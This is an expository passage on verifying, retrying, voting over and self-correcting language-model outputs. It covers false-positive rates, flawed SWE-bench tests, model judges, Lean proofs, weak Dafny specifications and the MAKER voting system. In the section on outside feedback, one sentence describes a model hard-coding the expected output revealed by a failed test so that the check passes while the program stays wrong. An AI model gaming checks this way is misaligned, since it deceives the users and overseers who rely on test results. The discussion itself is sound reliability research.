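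The constraints fixed wrong types and missing or misplaced fields. On the receipt task, two models gave prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With constraints, they wrote 4.98, and the values were correct because the models had read the receipt properly.

Llama 3.2 1B's average content score rose from 77.1% to 98.6% with the better engine. That is higher than the 77.7% the three-billion-parameter version scored without constraints, but the same engine raised the larger model to 99.1%. With only 14 tasks, each task is worth about seven points, so small differences between the models mean little.

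Constraints did not fix misread instructions. One task required a web search and an email. Qwen3 0.6B called only the search tool, with or without constraints, and its answer was valid because the schema required only one call or more. A developer could require two calls, but would have to know in advance that this request needed two. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls on this task with every required field filled in, and the automatic scoring gave it full marks even though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

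## Checking answers before accepting them

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a model's answers, such as a test, a person or a second model. For example, a person checking emails before they went out would stop one that consisted of "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", even though it satisfied the schema. The model writes its answers as before, and the verifier determines which ones reach the user. This can turn an erratic model into a fairly dependable source, but the user gets fewer answers because the verifier rejects some, including some correct ones.

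### How much a check improves accuracy

Suppose a model is right with probability $p$. A verifier accepts a right answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, its false-positive rate. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

$$q = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The numerator is the share of all answers that are right and pass, and the denominator is the share that pass. The table follows 1,000 answers through a check with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$:

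| Model's accuracy | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 5 | 810 | 51% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 25 | 450 | 90% |
| 98% | 931 | 2 | 49 | 18 | 99.8% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. When the model is right only 10% of the time, it gives so many wrong answers that the verifier accepts almost as many wrong answers as right ones. When the model is right 98% of the time, the verifier rejects 18 wrong answers and 49 right ones. The check is then worth doing only if a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

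The formula is simpler when written in odds, the number of right answers per wrong one:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, which is 9.5 here. A verifier that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however strict it is. Reducing false positives usually helps most. For the model with 10% accuracy, accepting every right answer would raise the final accuracy only from 51% to 53%, while cutting $f$ to 0.01 would raise it to 91%.

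Checking answers can lower a score when the checker rejects correct ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a coding agent solved 32.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. When a model had to approve each fix, the share fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent had only one attempt. The check presumably also reduced the number of wrong fixes, but the score doesn't reflect that because it counts a wrong fix the same as no fix.

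### What each kind of check establishes

| Check | What acceptance establishes | A wrong answer that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The answer has the required form | A three-day booking for a five-day trip |
| Type checker | The program obeys the language's rules about kinds of value | A function that subtracts instead of adding |
| Tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | A program that fails on an input nobody tested |
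| Proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | A valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended |
| Human review | A person found no error | A plausible mistake that the reviewer overlooked |
| Another model | A second model found no error | A mistake that both models make |
| The same model | The model found no error on a second look | A misreading that the model repeats |

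Among the mechanical checks, a proof checker establishes the most and a schema check the least. Type checkers and tests are hard to rank against each other because a type checker covers all inputs but only a narrow property, while tests cover the program's behavior on a few inputs.

People and models can judge things that no program can, such as whether an email makes sense. But they can also approve wrong answers, so the value of their approval depends on how often they are right. Having a model check its own work is the least reliable option, because it is likely to repeat the mistakes it made in answering.

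A different model provides only a partly independent check. Across 128 mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. On 38 of the problems, both models had success rates below 5%.

### How often tests are wrong

Tests can reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, out of the benchmark's 500, that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the audited problems.

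In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also require fixes for two others.

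Flaws like these lower $t$ rather than raise $f$. The audit concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests would show up, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It then audited that benchmark too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers identified tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 public tasks, and AI agents working under human supervision did so in 4.1%.

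Those figures are shares of tasks, not false-positive rates. Measuring $f$ directly requires a stricter check to determine which answers are wrong. Iyengar did this for programs that 17 models had written for HumanEval, using an extended set of tests as the stricter check. The original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had already reported in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that more accurate models have higher false-positive rates on such tests.

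A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only in unusual cases, which tests tend to omit. The strong model's accepted programs can still be right more often. If it were right 90% of the time and every right program passed, 97% of its accepted programs would be right, even with $f = 0.31$. For a model right 10% of the time, with $f = 0.015$, the figure would be 88%. But a team that switches to a better model can't assume that its tests will catch the same share of mistakes.

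### Model judges and human reviewers

Many teams use a language model as the judge when they have no test. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight such judges on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, a single judge accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. The ratio $t/f$ is only 1.8, so if a model were right half the time, about 65% of the answers such a judge accepted would be right. The judges were older models, and current ones may judge better.

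Asking more judges didn't help. The majority verdict of nine calls accepted 95.5% of right answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, which makes the ratio slightly worse. Voting reinforces the verdict most judges already give, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, that share would have been only about 15%.

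The effect of majority voting depends on the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority of nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call and 7% more right ones. The only way to know whether voting helps on a given task is to test the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

Users can adjust the passing mark of judges that give a score, which is one advantage these judges have over tests. Iyengar compared 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. With a fixed passing mark, 16 of them accepted wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. After Iyengar reset the mark for each Llama so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often.

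Human reviewers also miss errors. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release and did not catch the flawed tests. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while the agent review flagged 200.

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians reviewed it intensively, and after two months a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it, partly with the help of Richard Taylor. The review caught the error, but it took experts months, and few answers from a language model will get that much attention.

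### Proof-checked mathematics

A proof checker such as Lean brings $f$ close to zero. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The result is equally certain however the steps were found, so a model can find them by random sampling.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Dozens of agents running Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. Leftovers from those attempts make up about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

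Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already formalizing the theorem, compiled the code independently. He also ran a program that compares the theorem with a trusted statement of it, and reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the proof "checks out". Lean checked only that the proof was correct, not that it was well written. According to Anthropic, most of it is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

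In a later run, 1,000 agents with a newer model proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that this second proof was a seventh as long as the first. The agents started with 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the first proof, so the two runs were not fully independent. Still, the same task produced texts that differ by millions of lines, and both prove the theorem. Making the agents deterministic would not have increased anyone's confidence in either proof.

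On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could read that much in a day, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

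1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

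Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before this proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Sutherland confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official ones. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

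The classification of finite simple groups shows how much human review can miss. It is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints in tables, but 34 discrepancies were more significant and had to be resolved. The most substantial involved a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

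### What a proof checker can miss

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean. According to Lean's logical definition, a certain operation on a piece of text gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Anything can be proved from a contradiction like this, so the company could write a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as checked.

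The kernel was not at fault. The false proof depended on an extra axiom, in effect an assumption that the compiled code can be trusted, and Lean shows this axiom when asked to list the axioms a proof uses. Sutherland compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an affected version of Lean, but the list for that proof contained only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not use this loophole.

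A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one is harder to detect automatically. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). A short piece of Lean code seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, but it allows $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The formal statement is therefore false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

That mistake is harmless in one respect, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if the statement applied only to values of $n$ both above and below 2, it would apply to no values at all, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

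Sometimes the Lean code proves a real theorem, but not the paper's main one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily assume that it proved the conjecture.

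The statement of the classification theorem is hard to check because it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. He considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the strongest evidence that it is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too loose, because a list that admits too much is easier to prove complete.

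### Verified programs with weak specifications

Mathematicians generally agree on what a famous theorem states, but most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so someone has to write one. Often the model that writes the code also writes that statement.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification consists of a precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what the result must satisfy. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the postcondition for every permitted input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examines a function that should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too large. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. A function that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though the right answer is 462 when the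 ladder's single rung is at height 463 and the largest allowed step is 1.

They call a specification strong if it is unambiguous in *Djinnlang*'s sense, allowing exactly one output for each permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool alters the program and looks for a version that still passes verification but gives a different output. To show that a specification is strong, the tool uses Dafny to prove that any two outputs allowed for the same input are equal.

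Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 verified functions and found that 85% had weak specifications. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the larger benchmark was built by asking a model for one strong and one weak specification per task. The specifications labeled "strong" are more informative, and 70.2% of those in single-function files were actually weak. Human labels in the smaller benchmark were much more reliable. Silva and colleagues overturned 20 of 218, including 19 that had marked a weak specification as strong.

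A weak specification is sometimes right. Dijkstra's program for finding a position of the largest value may return either position when two are tied, so its specification should allow both. The ladder problem has only one right answer, so the weakness of its specification is an error. A strong specification can also be wrong, since the single output it requires may be incorrect.

Experts make specification errors in serious systems too. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. Its code carried out each request only once, but its specification did not require this. When other researchers removed the protection against duplicates, the program still passed verification. In a payment system, this fault could charge a customer twice. A later study found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, each of which would have allowed an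 incorrect program to pass verification.

A specification can also be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier reported no errors, even though the model-written specification allowed the function to turn "a" into any capital letter, not just "A", and excluded inputs such as "+", which the function handles correctly.

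Models are much better at writing syntactically valid specifications than useful ones. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), researchers asked models to add assertions, conditions that must hold at certain points in a program. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for valid syntax, 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for completeness, which measures whether the assertions catch faulty versions of the program. One assertion required a list's length to be at least zero, which is true of every list. Most weak specifications are less obvious. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failures by models writing Dafny and found 60 specifications that were too weak but only four that were trivial.

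Showing a model faulty code can lead it to write a specification with the same fault. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with programs that did not meet their written requirements. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that had valid syntax and matched the requirements. In two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications that followed the faulty code and 25 that were merely too weak. When a specification describes a bug as intended behavior, successful verification makes the bug look deliberate.

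One remedy is to test the specification with some right outputs and some wrong ones. A single wrong output, such as 0 for the ladder that needs 462 rungs, would expose the weak postcondition. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running specifications on such examples caught errors that model judges had missed. The examples have to come from someone who knows the right answers, and they test the specification only on the cases that person thought of.

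## Retrying, voting and asking for corrections

A check that rejects a wrong answer doesn't supply the right one. The usual next step is to run the model again, and there are three common ways to do this:

1. To redraw, the system samples an answer and checks it. If the answer fails, the system discards it and samples another from the same prompt. It stops when an answer passes or when it reaches a limit on the number of tries.
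2. To vote, the system samples several answers to the same prompt, extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. Researchers call this self-consistency. It needs no verifier, but a program must be able to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for emails.
3. To ask for a correction, the system checks an answer and, if it fails, adds the failed answer and the error message to the prompt. The model writes a revised answer, and the system checks that one.

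Retrying can help only if the next attempt can produce a different answer. A deterministic system gives the same answer each time it runs on the same prompt, just as a Fermat primality test with base 2 wrongly passes 2047 every time. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 but greedy decoding always picks a wrong one, a verifier would reject the same answer five times in a row, while five independent random samples would include at least one right answer 92% of the time.

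Variation between attempts can come from the sampling, the prompt or the feedback. Sampling is the simplest, but it helps little with questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. Rewording the prompt may help more, since the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* often failed only one version of a question. An error message also changes the prompt and, unlike a rewording, adds information.

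### Solvable and hopeless questions

If a model has a success rate of 0.3, five independent tries include at least one success with probability $1-0.7^5 = 0.83$. That figure assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model has a success rate of 0.6 on half the questions and 0 on the other half, its average is still 0.3, but five tries help much less:

| Success rate per try | Solved within five tries | Average calls per question |
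|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every question | 83% | 2.8 |
| 0.6 on half, 0 on half | 49% | 3.3 |

The number of calls is for a system that stops at the first success. The mixed set needs more calls because the system uses all five on every question it has no chance of answering correctly.

Real questions are closer to the mixed set. Iyengar found that Llama 3 8B solved competition mathematics problems on 27% of tries. If the problems were all equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries, but the expected share calculated from each problem's measured success rate was 61%. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

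It may seem sensible to spend more tries on harder questions. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, surveyed 221 papers on dividing up a model's computing budget and found at least 13 that do this. But if a question already has $k$ tries planned, one more try adds

$$p(1-p)^k$$

to the chance of solving it, because the extra try matters only if the first $k$ fail. After four tries, a fifth adds 0.1 percentage points for a question with $p = 0.8$, 8.2 points for one with $p = 0.2$ and 1.0 point for one with $p = 0.01$. The easy question is almost certainly solved already, and the hardest one will probably fail again.

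In tests on mathematics, code and formal proofs, the best rule that favored harder questions achieved at least half of the possible gain when the model could solve most of the questions, but at most 13% when the model failed most of them. A system with a verifier but no information about the questions can do no better than retry each unsolved question in turn. When Bae added a related model's past success rates on the same questions, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 tries per question.

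That gain almost vanished when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers. If the model solves a question on 1% of tries, such a verifier accepts about five wrong answers for every right one.

### More tries with an imperfect check

Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance that a system returns a right answer within $N$ tries. In the notation of the earlier acceptance formula, where $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are correct, it is

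$$S_N = q\,\bigl[1-(1-s)^N\bigr] \qquad\qquad s = pt + (1-p)f$$

Here $s$ is the chance that a single answer passes the check, so the bracket is the chance that at least one of $N$ answers passes. More tries raise the bracket towards 1 but don't change $q$, so the system's chance of returning a right answer to a given question can't exceed $q$.

Across a set of questions, extra tries can also lower the accuracy of the accepted answers. The table uses the earlier verifier, which accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the two sets of questions above:

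| Success rate per try | Tries allowed | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on every question | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 on every question | 5 | 71.3% | 17.5% | 80% |
| 0.3 on every question | 20 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 80% |
| 0.6 on half, 0 on half | 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 80% |
| 0.6 on half, 0 on half | 5 | 46.3% | 23.7% | 66% |
| 0.6 on half, 0 on half | 20 | 46.7% | 47.2% | 50% |

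In the mixed set, raising the limit from 5 tries to 20 adds 0.4 points of right answers and 23.5 points of wrong ones. After 5 tries, the system has already returned an answer to nearly all the solvable questions, so it uses the extra tries on unsolvable ones, where any answer it accepts is wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect in a paper first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used HumanEval's ordinary tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the stricter check. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost points, and returning nothing scored 0. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

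Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B imply that an accepted program is less likely to be right after each retry. The model solved easy tasks on 87% of attempts and hard ones on 13%, and 58% of the tasks were easy. The tests accepted every right program and 25% of wrong ones. At these rates, 84% of programs accepted on the first try would be right, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third try does more harm than good, even if computing is free.

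Retrying also can't always make up for using a weaker model. A weak model can't catch up if its accepted programs are right less often than a strong model's first tries. The best limit on retries varied between models and was much higher for some, such as Code Llama, because their share of wrong programs grew slowly.

In a later experiment, *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 8B make up to eight attempts at each mathematics problem. A program accepted the attempts whose final answers matched the answer key. Three mathematicians then reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from. They rejected 28% of solutions to problems where one of the first two attempts was accepted and the other was not, 35% where the first accepted attempt was the third or fourth, and 49% where it was between the fifth and the eighth.

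Many of the rejected solutions probably had the right final answer but faulty reasoning, so the rejection rates don't measure how often the final answer was wrong. The sample is too small to show a real difference between 28% and 35%, but the rise to 49% is unlikely to be chance. Two language models that reviewed larger samples also rejected more of the late successes, though they rejected fewer solutions overall.

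These problems largely disappear with a proof checker, which accepts almost no wrong answers, so extra tries mostly just use more computing time. With a weaker verifier, adding an independent check can help more than adding tries. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right. If a model is right 30% of the time, one check like the one above raises the share of accepted answers that are right to 80%, and two raise it to 97.5%. The checks need to make different mistakes, which is difficult to arrange with language-model judges.

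### Which answer wins a vote

On a question with two possible answers, taking the majority of five samples raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.68 or lowers it from 0.4 to 0.32. With 101 samples, the resulting rates are about 0.98 and 0.02. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a short proof of the general rule that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

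With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If it has a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong answers have 0.1 each, a large vote will almost always pick the right one. If one wrong answer has 0.4, a large vote will almost always pick that wrong answer.

Voting produced large gains on older models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM 540B scored 56.5% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with one sample, and 74.4% by generating 40 answers to each question and taking a vote. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that on newer models the gains level off early, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples. It suggests that the extra samples add noise on problems the model had already solved.

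A mixture of easy and hard questions can also cause such a fall. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half of a set of two-answer questions and 0.45 on the other half. One sample is right 67.5% of the time on average, and a majority vote of five samples is right 69.9% of the time. As more samples are added, the average falls towards 50%, because the vote's accuracy soon reaches nearly 100% on the easier half but keeps falling towards 0% on the harder half.

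Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, estimated how much voting is wasted when models have about 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. They compared voting over five answers on every question with an ideal rule based on advance knowledge of which questions a vote will help. In all 12 settings, the ideal rule was more accurate and used 23% to 30% of the computing. No real system has that knowledge, so these savings are an upper limit for any practical rule.

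A vote can't return an answer that isn't among the samples. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each gave 16 responses to 150 questions. The majority was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7%. A perfect judge choosing among the responses would therefore have raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points. In the remaining 12.3% of cases, none of the responses was right.

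The size of the majority is also a useful but imperfect sign of whether an answer is right. If two wrong answers are equally likely, neither can have a probability above one half, so an answer that gets well over half of a large vote is probably right. But even 95% agreement doesn't show that an answer is right if all the model's errors give the same wrong answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) measured how widely the errors spread in cases where the most common answer was wrong. The spread was typically equivalent to having between 1.33 and 1.5 equally likely wrong answers, so agreement would have to exceed roughly 67% to 75% to rule out an error. In cases with less spread, it would have to be higher.

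### Errors that models share

Asking several models should help if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

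At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers, because if 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ forecasters are equally good and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's error variance:

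$$\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With three forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, 47% of the variance remains. With a correlation of 0.77, 85% remains, even though consulting three models costs three times as much as consulting one. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot reduce the remaining variance below 77%.

Better models may still make the same errors as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or architecture. Iyengar estimated that combining Llama 3 8B with Gemma 7B would add 5 points on competition mathematics if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. Of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 systems submitted to the benchmark, though faulty tests may account for some of those.

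Taking a vote among different models can still be better than asking one model repeatedly. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that a single model tends to repeat its own errors, while different models may make different errors, so the right answer can get the most votes. However, no vote can detect a mistake that all the models share. The paper also found that agreement among one model's samples can be a better guide to whether an answer is right than agreement among different models, even when the single model's vote is less accurate.

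### A million steps without an error

Voting has had striking success on a long task made of very small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

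A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Their system, MAKER, does three things to prevent this:

1. It splits the task into single moves. Each call to the model includes the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the new position.
2. It votes on every move. It keeps sampling until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
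3. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples a replacement.

Suppose each sample is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong samples agree on one alternative. The chance that the right answer is first to lead by $k$ votes is then

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and $k = 3$, a vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the whole task has a 99.9% chance of success. With an error rate of 1 in 100, the chance of success is 34% for $k = 3$ and 99% for $k = 4$. Requiring a lead of one more vote makes this much difference because it reduces the errors at every step by a factor of about 100.

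Splitting the task matters because voting works only if several attempts produce the same right answer. If the model had to write 1,000 moves at a time with a 1% error rate per move, almost every attempt would contain a mistake, so the right sequence would rarely appear even once. By the paper's formula, voting on these sequences would cost over 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model for its time, and it completed every move correctly. It needed at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. They set the temperature to 0 for the first vote on each move and 0.1 for the rest. Even this small amount of randomness was usually enough to keep the model from repeating an error. In an earlier trial, they ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice at a temperature of 0.1, and no move was wrong both times.

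One move needed 18 votes. In some of the wrong answers, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, took the bottom disk for the top one, and proposed the same illegal move. The printed examples give different positions after that move, so the system counted them as different answers. If the misreading had always led to the same position, the votes for these answers would have counted together against the right one.

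Discarding suspicious answers helped with such cases. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding malformed answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. In this system, broken formatting was a useful sign that an answer was unreliable, and constrained decoding would have hidden that sign.

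The experiment shows that voting can make a long chain of simple steps extremely reliable, but the task suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the full strategy, each move had one right answer, and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. One perfect run can't confirm the predicted success rate. In a preliminary test, a more general version of the system, which also divides the task into steps, solved all the five-digit multiplications and about 95% of the six-digit ones. It is less clear how to divide a legal opinion or a software design into steps that a model nearly always gets right.

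### Corrections with and without outside feedback

A correction loop reuses the failed answer, which can save work if the answer is nearly right, but the input grows with each round. If the question and each answer are 1,000 tokens long, five independent tries use 5,000 tokens of input. Five rounds in which the model sees all its earlier answers use 15,000, plus the error messages. Both produce 5,000 tokens of output.

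Feedback can come from outside the model, such as a compiler error or a user's complaint. In intrinsic self-correction, the model only rereads its own answer and decides whether to change it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that success with outside feedback doesn't show that a model can find its own mistakes. It describes the evidence on intrinsic correction as mixed and argues that the effect depends on the task.

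Part of the reason is that a model revising its own work can spoil right answers. If it starts with accuracy $A$, spoils a share $b$ of its right answers and repairs a share $c$ of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

$$A(1-b) + (1-A)c$$

If revision makes a right answer wrong with probability $b = 0.05$ and a wrong answer right with probability $c = 0.3$, a model with 50% accuracy improves to 62.5%, but one with 90% accuracy falls to 88.5%. The more accurate model gets worse because it has many more right answers that revision can make wrong. With a reliable outside check, the system asks for a revision only when an answer fails the check, which largely avoids this loss.

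*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) measured how much outside feedback adds. A large and a small model revised faulty responses, with or without a comment describing the problem. Some of the responses came from real use, and the researchers had deliberately damaged the others. The table gives the share of problems that the revision fixed:

| Model and responses | Without feedback | With feedback |
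|---|---|---|
| Large model, damaged responses | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, damaged responses | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real responses | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real responses | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped the small model most, but the large one also missed many problems that users could point out. The responses already had something wrong with them, so these figures correspond to $c$ in the formula above and don't measure how often the models would spoil a good response.

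Other results are more favorable to intrinsic correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains both with and without outside help, especially on complex tasks, though the gains were steadier with outside help. These studies used different tasks and methods, so both results can be right.

Outside feedback doesn't guarantee a repair either. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models struggle to make full use of it. Feedback can also help a model pass a check without solving the task. If a failed test reveals the expected output for one input, the model can hard-code that output and leave the program wrong for all other inputs.

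### Forcing the diagnosis into a form

Vague feedback is hard to act on, so a developer might use constrained decoding to make the model's diagnosis of its mistakes more precise. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested this with Qwen3 8B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. After a wrong answer, the model diagnosed its mistake and tried again, up to five times in all. It wrote the diagnosis freely in one version, while in the other a schema required it to choose one of five error types, such as a made-up fact or a formatting mismatch, and to write a rule for the next attempt.

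Accuracy was 50% with free diagnoses and 38% with the schema. Only the free version solved 23 of the questions, and only the schema version solved another 11. If the two versions were equally good, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence that the schema does harm is suggestive but not strong. In earlier runs, free diagnosis had solved 55 of the 100 questions after a failed first try and had not solved the other 45. This may have favored the free version.

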